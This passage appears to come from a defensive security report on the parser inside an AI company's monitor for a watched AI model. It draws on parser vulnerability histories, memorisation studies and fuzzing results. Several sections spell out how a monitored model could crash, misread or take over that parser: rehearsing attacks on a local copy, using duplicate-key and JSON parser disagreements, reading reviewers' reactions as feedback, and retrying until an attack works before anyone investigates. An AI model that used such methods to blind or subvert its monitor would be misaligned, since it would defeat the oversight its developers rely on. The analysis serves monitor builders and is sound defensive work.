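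Jurczyk (2020), of Google's Project Zero, came across the codec in late 2019, during a team exercise on Samsung phones. One of the first tests changed the image dimensions in a valid file from 344 by 344 pixels to 1,368 by 1,368 by flipping one bit in each number, and the phone's Gallery app crashed. Jurczyk then sent the file as a multimedia message, and the Messages app crashed before anyone opened the message. Jurczyk wrote that "no decently tested image parser would crash on such an obvious inconsistency".

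Jurczyk then ran a proper fuzzing campaign. Jurczyk had no source code, so the fuzzer ran the phone's compiled library in an emulator on ordinary servers. In about four weeks it reached about 87 percent of the codec's code and produced 5,218 distinct crashes by Jurczyk's count. The number of flaws is smaller, because one flaw can cause several different crashes. Nearly two thirds of the crashes came from reading a single byte at an invalid address, a sign that the code made few or no checks for the end of the input. Another 174 came from writing to an invalid address, an error that can lead to a takeover. Jurczyk went on to build an attack that took over the Messages app on a new Samsung phone in about 100 minutes on average, without the owner doing anything. Samsung released fixes in May 2020.

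These flaws survived for more than five years mainly because few people knew that the codec existed. Its source was closed, almost nobody mentioned it online, and it was in a part of Android where researchers didn't expect to find a phone maker's own code. Another Project Zero researcher had reported flaws in Samsung's image-handling code in 2015, some of it also by Quramsoft, but nobody noticed Qmage. Jurczyk thought that probably nobody had ever fuzzed or audited the codec, and that its programmers may never have meant it to read untrusted files.

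Early testing would have caught many of the flaws. Changing two numbers in one file was enough to reveal a serious problem, and a fuzzer makes changes like that within seconds. Quramsoft also had the source code, so fuzzing would have been easier for the company than it was for Jurczyk.

Like the parser that Witty attacked, Qmage was in a product that anyone could buy, so it is better evidence of how many flaws an untested parser can have than of how easily an attacker could break one on a company's private server. But an AI company could easily repeat the underlying mistake by reusing an in-house log reader, written for its own server logs, to parse telemetry from a model. The log reader would seem to have worked well for years, though it would never have been exposed to hostile input.

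### Cloudflare's HTML parser

Cloudflare passes web pages from its customers' sites to visitors and can change them on the way, for example to hide email addresses from bots. This requires an HTML parser, and from its early days Cloudflare used one that its own engineers had written. That parser is more like a monitor's parser than Qmage is, because it ran on the company's servers and wasn't part of a product that people could buy.

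In February 2017 Cloudflare (2017) explained how the parser had leaked private data. The engineers had written the parsing rules in Ragel, a tool that turns such rules into C code. The generated code read the page one character at a time and checked at each step whether its position equaled the end of the data. The rule for a page that broke off in the middle of a tag, such as `<script type=`, lacked an instruction to step back one character, so the position could skip past the end without ever equaling it. The parser then kept reading whatever came next in memory. A check for a position at or beyond the end would have stopped it.

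The mistake did no visible harm for years. The web server always sent the parser an empty block after the last piece of a page, so the last piece was never marked as final and the faulty rule didn't run. Then Cloudflare began replacing the parser with a new one. When both parsers handled the same page, the last piece was marked as final and the faulty rule ran. Some pages then contained parts of the servers' memory, including cookies and login tokens from other customers' sites.

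The leak may have started in September 2016 and was worst from 13 to 18 February 2017, when about one request in 3.3 million could have leaked data. It ended after Ormandy, who had earlier taken over the FireEye appliance, noticed corrupted pages and contacted Cloudflare. The company switched off the main cause 47 minutes after it received the details. By then search engines had stored leaked memory from 770 web addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

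Cloudflare's staff started fuzzing the old parser and testing it on malformed pages from the web only after the leak. They also added a bounds check everywhere the generated code read a character, which would have stopped the leak on its own. Real web pages would have been useful test data, because about 0.06 percent of websites ended in a broken tag of this kind, or about six in a sample of 10,000.

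But to find the flaw, a tester would have had to vary how the data arrived as well as the data itself. If the tester had copied the production setup, with its empty final block, the parser would probably have passed every time. A monitor's builder can vary the arrival of data by splitting each test record at every possible point, and by rerunning the tests whenever the harness or the link starts to send data differently. In a monitor, this kind of flaw would probably cause a misreading.

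Cloudflare's experience also suggests that new code isn't always the riskier part. The flaw was in its old parser, although its engineers had been so worried about the new one that they spent hours checking it for security problems.

### What AI review finds in less examined projects

Companies rarely publish the flaws in their private code, but Cloudflare is one exception. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its most critical systems in the spring of 2026, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Nobody can calculate a flaw rate from these numbers without knowing how much code the company scanned. Most of the other evidence comes from open-source projects that have had less attention than Firefox or curl.

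Perfetto is a Google tool for recording what a computer is doing and finding out why it is slow. Its trace processor is a C++ library that reads these recordings in several formats, much as a monitor reads logs. Maganti (2026) writes in *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* that after a team inside Google began scanning it with AI, the project received 21 bug reports, of which 17 were real. Ten of the 17 were missing bounds checks, and in five the program kept using memory it had already released. In one bug, the code copied a name from the recording into a fixed-size space and checked the length only in debug builds.

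Google's fuzzers had already found the library's easy bugs and then very little else, so these 17 bugs remained after nine years of development and a fair amount of fuzzing. Maganti thought the reports would eventually stop, because the scanner seemed to work through the code one part at a time and seldom returned to earlier parts. However, Maganti also warned against generalising from one project.

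The radare2 case is larger. radare2 is a toolkit for taking compiled programs apart, so it has to parse many file formats. One person, who writes as pancake, maintains most of its more than one million lines of code as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake's account, describes how Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent 372 reports at once. pancake could find no false alarms among them and fixed about 200 in four days. The project had already been through years of fuzzing and other automated checks, and pancake had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. By following up each report and looking for similar mistakes nearby, pancake reached roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a redesign.

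The same service found 41 real bugs in curl in November, compared with the total of 372 for radare2, but much of that difference comes from size, because radare2 is about six times as long. The rate is about 0.23 per thousand lines for curl and at most 0.37 for radare2. The gap in severity may well be bigger, since the curl findings were all minor, while the radare2 reports included ways to run commands on the user's machine.

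None of these cases gives an average rate. Developers tend to write about a scan when it finds surprisingly many flaws, as with radare2, or surprisingly few, as with curl in May. Qmage and Cloudflare's parser are well known because they had serious flaws, and a private parser that works without trouble for ten years doesn't get an incident report.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, or about 7.5 per project. Perfetto's 17 is a little more than twice that average, and radare2's 372 is about 50 times as many. But the average doesn't account for project size, and Anthropic had found many more candidates than it had checked and reported. It had also sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The average combines obscure projects with very popular ones such as OpenSSL, so it can't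 show how much worse the obscure ones are.

### Size against density

The number of flaws an attacker can reach is roughly the flaws per line multiplied by the lines of code that the input can reach. A private parser usually has more flaws per line, but its input may reach far fewer lines.

Suppose a vetted library has one vulnerability in every 10,000 lines, and a new 1,000-line private parser has five times as many per line. These numbers are illustrative, although five falls within Google's range. The monitor's input can reach 20,000 lines of the library in one case and only 2,000 in the other.

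| Parser | Reachable lines | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Expected flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private parser | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Library, many features reachable | 20,000 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Library, few features reachable | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |

(The last column assumes that flaws occur independently of each other.)

The private parser has a quarter as many flaws as the larger library and two and a half times as many as the smaller one. It would have the same number as a library with 5,000 reachable lines, five times the parser's length, whatever flaw rate one assumes for the library.

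The result therefore depends on the factor of five, which is the least certain number in the example. Google's range comes from comparing new and old code inside projects where experienced reviewers and automated tests check every change. A private parser without those checks could easily have more flaws per line than Chrome's new code. If it had 20 times as many flaws per line as the library, it would have as many flaws as the 20,000-line library and ten times as many as the small one. If good testing reduced the factor to two, the private parser would have fewer flaws than any library with more than 2,000 reachable lines.

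The history of Qmage suggests that the amount of code strongly affects the number of flaws, even when quality is uniformly poor. The codec's newest version roughly doubled the compiled code, from 425 to 908 kilobytes, and Jurczyk found that the new format added as many crashes as the previous two versions combined.

A builder can roughly estimate a library's reachable lines by fuzzing it through the monitor's own function and counting the lines that run. The true number will be somewhat higher, because the fuzzer won't reach every line that it could. For records in plain JSON, the small-library row is probably realistic, since all of cJSON is only a few thousand lines. In that case, a private JSON parser would have more flaws than the library unless its builder tested it unusually well. The large-library row is more realistic for a tool like Perfetto's trace processor, which reads many formats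 when the monitor needs only one.

The calculation also treats all flaws as equal, which makes the private parser look safer than it is. After years of fuzzing, the flaws left in a library tend to need very unusual input to trigger them, as the one in libwebp did. A new parser still has flaws that are easy to trigger, and a strange record might be enough even if it wasn't meant as an attack.

### What a rewrite loses

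Old parsers also contain fixes for a lot of strange input. Over the years, users of a popular library run into numbers that are too big to store, text that stops halfway through a character, or lists nested thousands of levels deep. Each time, someone reports the problem and a developer adds a few lines to handle it. These lines often look pointless to a newcomer, and the format's specification may not mention the problem, so a programmer who starts again from the specification will probably miss some of them. One of the 17 bugs in Perfetto was of this sort. The code called itself once for each level of nesting, with no limit, so a deeply nested file could make it run out of stack space.

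The evidence on how much a rewrite loses is mostly developers' judgement, so the loss is hard to estimate. Maganti would choose the memory-safe language Rust for the trace processor if starting today, but wasn't comfortable rewriting the whole project at once. pancake found that the patches Anthropic supplied with its reports often missed design decisions that mattered to the fix, even though they were small changes to existing code. Cloudflare's rewrite suggests a smaller loss, since the company found no problems in the new parser itself and considered it faster and much easier to maintain.

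A rewrite probably does less harm to a monitor than to a browser, because a browser has to handle every broken page on the web, while a monitor reads records from one harness in one format and can reject anything else. But the monitor can't reject odd text inside a valid field, since the watched model may have good reasons to produce it, and a fix missing from the rewrite is most likely to cause a misreading there. The builder can recover some of the lost knowledge by testing the private parser on inputs from the test files and old bug reports of public libraries for the same format.

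## What does a model gain from having seen the code in training?

A model that has seen a library's source code in training can probably attack the library more easily. But a copy to test attacks on would probably help it more, and the model can have one regardless of its training, because popular libraries are often already installed on the machine where it works.

People who say that a model knows a library can mean four things. Suppose a JSON library once failed to check the length of a string. The model may recall the code well enough to write out the library's string function from memory. It may know the published flaws, including which versions mishandle long strings and perhaps an input that crashes them. It may know that JSON parsers often fail on the same kinds of strange input, such as deep nesting, and try those on any JSON parser. Or it may have a copy of the library and rehearse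 attacks by running the code on one candidate after another until something breaks.

### How much source code models remember

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tested whether 13 models could build 186 software projects from written specifications, starting with an empty folder for each. Each specification described a public project on GitHub. The models had no network access, so any long stretch of the original code in their work had to come from memory. About a quarter of the projects were parsers, language tools or tools for data formats.

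The researchers measured copying with "12-gram containment". They split each program into tokens (here, names, numbers and symbols) and looked at every run of 12 tokens in a row:

containment = runs in the model's code that also occur in the original ÷ all runs in the model's code

Take a length check like this one:

`if (length > end - pos) { return 0; } pos += length;`

The line has 17 tokens, which make six overlapping runs of 12. A model that reproduces it exactly scores six out of six. If the model writes `size` instead of `length`, only one run matches, and the score is 17 percent. If it renames `pos` instead, the score is zero, because `pos` occurs in every run. The code does the same thing in all three cases. A high score is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a model can remember the code and still score low.

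Three of Anthropic's models copied the most:

| Model | Projects over 50% containment | Projects over 75% | Success rate on the projects over 50%, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 9.6 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 5.3 points higher |

Each of the three had at least one project where about 98 percent of the model's code matched the original. Eight of the other ten models had no project above 50 percent. The score doesn't show how much of the original a model remembered, because it covers only the code the model wrote, and the models generally wrote much less code than the original developers.

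Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested recall more directly in an Amazon study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They showed models the first 40 percent of a block of changed code from a public project and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, continued 19 percent of the blocks almost word for word. The rate was 15 percent for Fable 5, 14 percent for Opus 5, and below 2 percent for every GPT, GLM and Kimi model.

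Older models did worse on a similar test. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the first half of each of 100 functions from public C and C++ projects. None completed any function, even approximately. The tests differ in programming language and length, so comparing them can't show how fast recall has grown. GPT-6 Astra also scored below 2 percent on the Amazon test, so a newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily remember more.

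Studies of open models have found similar results. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families whose training data are public. Within each family, larger models memorized more, but the rate of memorization differed between families by a factor of up to 100. In most of the models, code and other strictly structured text made up the largest share of the memorized text.

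Models probably remember popular code better than obscure code. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) gave models extra training on a known set of files and found that the models memorised frequent and predictable snippets best. A widely used parser fits that description because programmers often copy small libraries such as cJSON into their own projects, so a crawl of public code contains many copies.

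Text comparisons also miss code that a model remembers but writes differently. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after training on particular functions. They ran the models' code and the original on the same inputs to check whether the two behaved alike. Only the later version of each model reproduced between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions in reworded form. These functions had distinctive logic, so the later version is unlikely to have arrived at them by general skill.

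Instead of relying on averages like these, an AI company can show its own model the first half of each function in the parser the company is considering and see how the model continues. The test has to allow for refusals, because a model that declines to reproduce code may still remember it. Opus 5 declined to reproduce source text in about a third of the Amazon tests.

### What recall is worth

Recall gave the models little help on ordinary programming tasks. The success rates in the table are barely higher for projects that the models had partly memorised, and with only about 25 projects in the group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points. Cuadron and Gupta also found no measurable advantage, though their margins of error were wide. Opus 5.5 had reproduced 27 blocks of code exactly, but its solutions to the programming tasks those blocks came from contained on average only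 a fifth of the remembered lines. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar check on tasks that restructure existing code, where even successful solutions looked like independent work.

Attacking a library is a different task from writing one, and nobody seems to have tested how much recalling the code helps with an attack. Imperfect recall may help less with attacking than with writing, because a flaw can depend on a single symbol, as with the end-of-data check in Cloudflare's HTML parser. A model that remembers nearly all of a parser may write such a check correctly from habit and never see the flaw. If a model rebuilds the library from memory to practise on, the copy is useful only if it has the same flaws as the original.

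A model that can open the library's files gains almost nothing from remembering them, since reading them is more reliable. Memory of the code matters mostly for a model with no copy of the library and no internet access.

### Known flaws and general skill

A model might find flaws in a parser because it remembers published ones or because it has learned what flaws look like. A private parser has no published flaws to remember, but a model could still find its flaws through general skill.

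*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate understanding from memorisation in eight open models. For tasks that start from existing code, it replaces variable names with random ones, a few more at each of five levels. The program still does the same thing, so the changes should lower the score of a model that memorised the text but not of one that understood the program. The reported result is the largest drop in score from one level to the next. If a model's score goes from 0.80 to 0.78 and then to 0.77, the largest drop is 0.02. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.30 in one step, the drop is 0.50, which suggests memorisation.

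The result stayed below 0.1 for every model on CVEFixes, a public collection of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. These low results suggest that the models recognise common kinds of flaw, a skill that should carry over to code they have never seen. Many researchers had suspected instead that models only remembered the collection.

One collection is weak evidence for that, however. The results for the other five vulnerability collections were between 0.4 and 0.8, which could come from memorisation or from a poor grasp of the task. Djiré and colleagues also note that a model that has seen the same code very many times may learn to tolerate small changes around it, so the low result might reflect heavy memorisation. A model that mostly guesses would get a low result too, because its performance would drop little when the names change. The models were small (7 to 33 billion parameters). They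 could also read the code they were tested on, so the result is much more relevant to a private parser whose source has leaked than to one the model can't read.

*CheckerBench* (2026) offers newer evidence from much stronger models. Its tasks require an agent to read a description of a vulnerability and write a program that detects it. On 100 of the tasks, replacing the identifiers in the description reduced how often Claude Opus 4.8 could name the exact CVE entry from 10 percent to 1 percent, but its success rate on the task fell by only 3 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed almost the same pattern. Familiar names seem to matter much more for recalling a particular flaw than for writing a program that detects it.

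Renaming everything in a public library may stop a model from recognising the source, but it doesn't make the library safe. The renamed version handles input the same way, so an attack that works on the original will work on it too.

Remembering the answers helps when the same flaws come up again. Evertz and colleagues trained a small model to detect vulnerable functions and deliberately leaked part of the test into its training data. When they leaked a fifth of the test, the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms) rose by between 0.08 and 0.11, and it kept rising almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The model trained on the leaked examples ten times with the correct answers attached, which probably helped it more directly than reading about a flaw on the web helps a large model.

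### What a patch takes away

A model's training data end at some date, its training cutoff. What the model has learned about a library's flaws therefore describes the library as it was then, while the monitor may run a later version. Suppose the data end in January 2026:

| The flaw | The monitor's version | What training gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Published before January | Has the fix | Hints about similar mistakes |
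| Published before January | Lacks the fix | A known way in, perhaps with a working example |
| In the code in January, found later | Lacks the fix | The faulty code, but no warning that it is faulty |
| Added to the code after January | Has the flaw | Nothing specific |

The second row describes the dangerous case, which the builder can avoid. A model's cutoff normally falls months before its release, so the company has time to install every fix that predates the cutoff before it deploys the model. The other rows assume that the model can't look things up. A model with internet access can read about flaws published yesterday, so the cutoff gives little protection.

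In tests where models reproduce known flaws, it has made surprisingly little difference whether the flaws came before or after the model's training cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an AI system that tried, without internet access, to trigger 100 Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed. Developers had submitted 58 of the fixes before the model's cutoff and 42 after it. The system succeeded on roughly half of the earlier group. Its success didn't depend noticeably on the date, but it did depend on whether the developers had attached an informative description to the fix. In *SEC-bench* (2025), two older models did no better overall on flaws from before their cutoffs. That comparison used only 15 flaws from before each cutoff and 15 from after, so its gaps of 6.7 percentage points amount to one flaw.

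These tests gave the models a lot of material, so memory could probably add little. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) warns that a model that reproduces a known vulnerability may just be remembering its disclosure, and this is hard to rule out for a single flaw. But the kernel results suggest that a good description of the fix helps more than having seen the flaw in training, and anyone can read such descriptions for a public library.

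Some knowledge stays useful after the patch. The same programmer may have made the same mistake nearby, as pancake found when following up the reports on radare2, and the fix may be incomplete. The model also knows how the library behaves in cases that nobody regards as flaws. When a key is repeated, for example, Python's standard JSON module keeps the last value, while cJSON's lookup function returns the first. Developers are unlikely to change this, because other people's programs may depend on it. A model that knows which library the monitor uses could write a record that the monitor misreads, even if the library has no flaws.

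### Rehearsal

To rehearse, a model needs the code and somewhere to run it. A coding agent usually has both. Ding and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet but gave each one a container with all the public packages its project required. Cuadron and Gupta did the same with about 3,000 Python packages. The agents needed these packages because most software can't run without its dependencies. But if the monitor's parser is a popular Python package, a watched model may well find it in its working folder, and Python's JSON module comes with Python itself.

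A model with a copy of the parser can search for a way to make a record of a harmful command look harmless to the monitor. It can write a short script that parses a candidate record and prints the resulting fields, then try thousands of variations in a few minutes and send only one that works.

Difficult attacks seem to take many tries. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested agents on real flaws in operating system kernels. In attempts on five of these flaws, one succeeded after 317 tool calls (commands and other actions) and the other four failed after 600. A kernel is a much harder target than a small parser, so these numbers don't apply directly to parsers. But even a capable agent with a running copy of its target may need hundreds of steps, so a correct first guess seems unlikely for an attack of that kind.

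Ordinary programming gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps. When Cuadron and Gupta let agents carry on after an unnoticed mistake, the agents repaired 8 to 30 percent of the newly failing tests in their next task. After a single message that a check had failed, with no details, they repaired 28 to 60 percent. Repairing one's own program and breaking someone else's are different tasks, but both involve trying something and finding out whether it worked. A rehearsing model also gets much more feedback than one message, since it can see exactly where the parser stopped and why.

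Rehearsal is limited because the copy in the model's environment may be a different version from the monitor's, and the model can't check over a one-way link. A similar version may be close enough for rehearsing a crash or a misreading. Taking over the monitor requires a much closer match, as with the curl flaw in October, and an attempt without one may only crash the monitor.

The monitor might also detect the rehearsal, because the telemetry includes the model's commands. Feeding broken records to a JSON parser should look suspicious if the agent's task is to fix a web page, but it is routine if the task is to test software that uses JSON.

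A builder can make it harder for the watched model to rehearse by choosing a well-tested library that the model's projects don't use and keeping it off the model's machines. This only works if the model can't download the library.

### What a private parser denies the model

A model can't recall any of a private parser's code from training, but an attacker probably loses little from this. The model also has no published flaws in the parser to remember, though a public library with every fix installed gives nearly the same protection against known flaws.

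When a model can't get a copy of the parser, its biggest disadvantage is that it can't test an attack before sending it. It still has its knowledge of typical weak points, so it will try false lengths, deep nesting and repeated keys, which may work if the builder never tested for them.

This holds only if the parser is unknown to the model. Programmers often start from code they already have, and a private parser built from public code can inherit its flaws. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 public code repositories created after the stated cutoffs of three models. About 15 percent showed strong signs of memorisation, apparently because new projects reuse old code. At the threshold used, about 5 percent would show such signs by chance, so the true share may be nearer 10 percent. A model may also be able to guess parts of a parser that a similar model wrote.

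A model can also get the parser from the company itself. AI companies use their own models as coding agents, and an agent with access to the company's code could open the parser's file and run it. Meeus and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on records of coding sessions, so a session in which an agent helped fix the parser could end up in the next model's training data. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the parser out of its training data and out of every folder its agents can read.

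## Can an attacker break a parser it has never seen?

An attacker that has never seen a parser can probably still crash it if the builder tested it poorly, because a crash needs only one input that the programmer didn't foresee. The attacker may also be able to make the parser misread a record. This requires guessing how the parser handles an ambiguous record, and there may be only two or three likely answers. Taking over the parser usually requires exact knowledge of the code and of where the program keeps its data in memory, which is much harder to guess.

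In this report, a blind attack is one where the attacker can't see the code under attack and gets no reply showing whether the attack worked. A monitored model would have to attack blind if its monitor used a private parser behind a one-way link.

### Crashing programs with random input

The best evidence about crashes comes from tests that used no knowledge of the target. One stormy night in the 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain added stray characters to the commands, which crashed a surprising number of standard programs. This led to the first fuzzing study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989).

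In the original fuzz test, researchers fed streams of 1,000 to 100,000 random characters to 88 programs that came with the Unix operating system, including editors, compilers and mail programs. A program failed if it crashed or hung, meaning it never finished running. The researchers didn't check whether its output was correct. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) repeated the test with inputs of up to about 100 million characters.

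| Study | System | Programs tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, published in 1990 | HP | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| | VAX | 85 | 25 | 29% |
| | Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| | Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26% |
| | Sun | 83 | 21 | 25% |
| | AIX | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Repeat in 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| | macOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |

The fall in the failure rate is hard to interpret because the programs and inputs changed. Nine of the programs that failed in 2020 failed only on inputs larger than any in the first study. In the group's tests of Linux, the failure rate rose from 9 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 2020.

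Some of the 2020 failures needed almost no input. Bison, a tool for building parsers, hung on a file containing a single carriage return. Several flaws had been in the code since 1994, so decades of everyday use had not removed mistakes that a simple random test could find. Earlier, in *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that about 40 percent of the bugs from the first study were still there, even though the group had published the faulty lines of code.

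### How far this applies to a monitor

These percentages are the share of programs that broke on at least one of the many inputs they received, so they don't measure the chance that one strange record breaks a parser.

Most command-line tools read files that belong to the person running them, so their programmers had little reason to plan for hostile input. Programs that take data from strangers did better. In 1995 the group sent random data to network services, such as remote login and file transfer, on three systems and couldn't crash any of the services. A monitor's parser is more like a network service, but a parser that a team writes in a hurry may be as fragile as a command-line tool.

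Random bytes are also a weak test of a parser for a structured format, because most random inputs fail the first check. The 1995 study showed this in programs for the X Window System, which provides windows and menus on Unix. Entirely random messages mostly exercised the code that reads the message format. As the testers made the messages more valid, they reached deeper code and found more bugs. Even when every message was a legal keystroke or mouse event, 10 of the 38 applications crashed or hung. A watched model is in a similar position, because the harness puts whatever the model writes into a valid record.

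Today an AI system might well write the private parser. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. They tested the new and the standard versions with random input and a modern coverage-guided fuzzer. The standard versions had 19 distinct failures and the AI-written ones had five. Three of those five, including both crashes, came from public libraries that the new programs used. The other two were calculations in the new code that took so long that the testers counted them as hangs.

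This is encouraging for private parsers, although the new programs were reviewed unusually carefully. Separate agents checked each program for security flaws and sent it back for repair, in one case through 14 rounds. The hangs still matter, because a monitor that spends hours on one record has stopped monitoring, as it would if it had crashed. A time limit on each record would contain the problem, as long as exceeding it raises an alarm.

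### What the format gives away

Keeping a parser's code private doesn't hide what the parser does. A monitored model writes much of the telemetry, so it can probably work out most of the format, and it can target the mistakes programmers tend to make with that format. It therefore has more information than a random input generator for finding inputs that break the parser.

Length fields are one example. Even if the model can't change the length that the harness writes, it can choose how long its text is, and the usual limits on a field's size are easy to guess. A parser that works for every ordinary record may fail just past one of those limits.

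Deep nesting, which caused one of the Perfetto bugs, is another. The JSON standard allows parsers to limit the depth but doesn't require them to. A developer who published more than 300 JSON test files on seriot.ch (2016) found that deep nesting crashed two of five parsers written in C and two of three written in Objective-C. Those were public libraries, and some may have added limits since, but the author of a new parser can easily make the same mistake. Random input can expose this mistake too. In the 2020 tests, a Unix program that checks for matching pairs of markers had room for 100 open markers and never checked whether it had run out of room.

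Both of these mistakes usually lead to a crash, while repeated keys lead to a misreading. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026), 43 of 55 pairs of JSON parsers read at least one input with a repeated or disguised key differently. The harness writes the outer keys of a record, but AI agents often write their tool requests in JSON, so a model may be able to choose the keys inside those requests.

Parsers disagree about much more than keys. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) compared what 22 popular parsers wrote back out after reading the same valid JSON. In 24 hours, the tests found 29,266 inputs on which parsers disagreed. One Java library dropped every field whose value was null. Some parsers kept a very large whole number exactly, while others rounded it or returned nothing. cJSON cut a string short at a null character, which could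 cause a monitor to miss the end of a command.

Ordinary fuzzing would have missed most of this. The tests stopped reaching new code in the individual parsers after about ten minutes, but kept finding new combinations of behavior across parsers for the rest of the day. *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2024) attributes inconsistencies between JSON parsers mainly to their features and design choices rather than to bugs.

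Keeping a parser's code secret gives only modest protection against misreadings, because a model can sometimes guess how a parser behaves without seeing it. Eight of the 22 parsers, written in C, C++ and Java, agreed with each other on everything that Möller and colleagues compared. A model that assumed an unknown parser would behave like this group would have been completely right about 36 percent of the 22, and it could be right more often about any single question. A private parser may be less conventional than these popular ones, but its author has probably learned from the same standard and the same examples.

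A correct guess helps the model hide something only if it makes the monitor read a record differently from the program that acted on it. The builder can also remove some of the choices the model has to guess. If the parser rejects every record with a repeated key and raises an alarm, the model gains nothing by guessing whether it would have kept the first value or the last.

### Why takeovers need feedback

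A takeover requires the attacker to get many details right at once. Modern operating systems load programs at random places in memory, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of the code doesn't know where everything is on a particular machine. Getting a detail wrong usually causes a crash.

Feedback makes this kind of guessing far easier. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If the lock clicks whenever one dial is right, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Published blind attacks on server software relied on a similar signal. The attackers couldn't see the software, but they could tell when it crashed and restarted. A one-way link withholds that signal from the monitored model, so the model can't work out an attack one part at a time.

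The 2026 study of Linux utilities gives a rough measure of how much feedback helps a search for flaws. Both testing methods worked on nine of the ten programs, and together they found 21 distinct failures in the two versions of those nine. The random tests found eight, and the coverage-guided fuzzer, which tracked what code each input reached, found 17. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also varied the programs' options differently. A blind attacker is also worse off than the random tester, who saw each crash. Still, four failures turned up only in the random tests, so a search can succeed without detailed feedback.

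Nothing about a one-way link limits the model to a single attempt. It can keep sending strange records and hope that one works. What limits it is the chance that somebody notices the failed attempts. Suppose each attempt works with probability *p*, makes someone investigate with probability *q*, and otherwise has no effect. Then:

chance that an attempt works before anyone investigates = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

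If *p* is 0.5 percent and *q* is 10 percent, the model succeeds first about 5 percent of the time. If the monitor quietly discards records it can't read, *q* might be only 0.1 percent, which would raise the model's chance to 83 percent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts wouldn't all have the same odds, but secrecy and a one-way link probably protect a monitor much less if it ignores malformed records. If the model had a copy of the parser, it could make most of its failed attempts in rehearsal, where *q* may be close to zero.

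The formula fits misreadings and takeovers better than crashes. A crash does its damage immediately, but it should also be the easiest of the three for operators to notice, at least if the company treats a monitor that stops reporting as an emergency.

### Signals that could still leak

A one-way link stops the monitor from replying, but the watched model can still see how people react. If reviewers normally end a session soon after an alarm, the model can guess that there was no alarm when its session continues. If the company pauses its agents whenever the monitor stops, the model may infer from a pause that the monitor has crashed. A session can end or pause for many other reasons, so the model learns far less this way than it would from a rehearsal. Reviewers could make their reactions harder to interpret by varying how long they wait before acting, but a longer wait gives a harmful agent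 more time to act.

Training could leak more about the parser if the company uses the monitor's alarms to penalise the model. Over thousands of examples, training could favor whatever the monitor misses, even if the model never sees the parser's code. Keeping the parser private gives little protection against this. The company would have to keep that monitor's alarms out of training, or train the model with a separate monitor that runs different code.

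The model can also learn about the parser from routine work documents such as bug reports. If someone reports a parser crash, a coding agent with access to the company's bug tracker could read which record caused it. Bug reports therefore need the same protection as the parser's code.

### An attack that needed no replies

FORCEDENTRY, an attack on Apple devices, shows that an attacker who knows a parser exactly can break it without receiving any replies. In 2021 Citizen Lab found NSO Group's Pegasus spyware on a Saudi activist's phone. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) reported in *FORCEDENTRY* that the attack came through Apple's messaging service and used a flaw in Apple's image library. It worked on iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches without the victim clicking on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, called it one of the most technically sophisticated attacks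 they had seen.

The attackers sent a file disguised as a GIF image. The old image format inside it was flexible enough for the file to contain a complete simulated computer (Willison, 2021), so the attack could do its calculations on the phone without sending anything back or waiting for instructions. The attackers could design something this precise because they knew exactly how the decoder worked. Anyone could buy an iPhone and practise on it for as long as they liked. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021, according to AppleInsider.

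Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later attack that also arrived as an image in a message and needed no click. The attack used the flaw in libwebp that had survived years of fuzzing.

So a builder who chooses a public parser can't rely on a one-way link to prevent a takeover, because an attacker who can study the same code elsewhere may not need any reply. The link gives more protection with a private parser. FORCEDENTRY took rare human skill, but that is less reassuring now that AI agents have built a working attack on Chrome.

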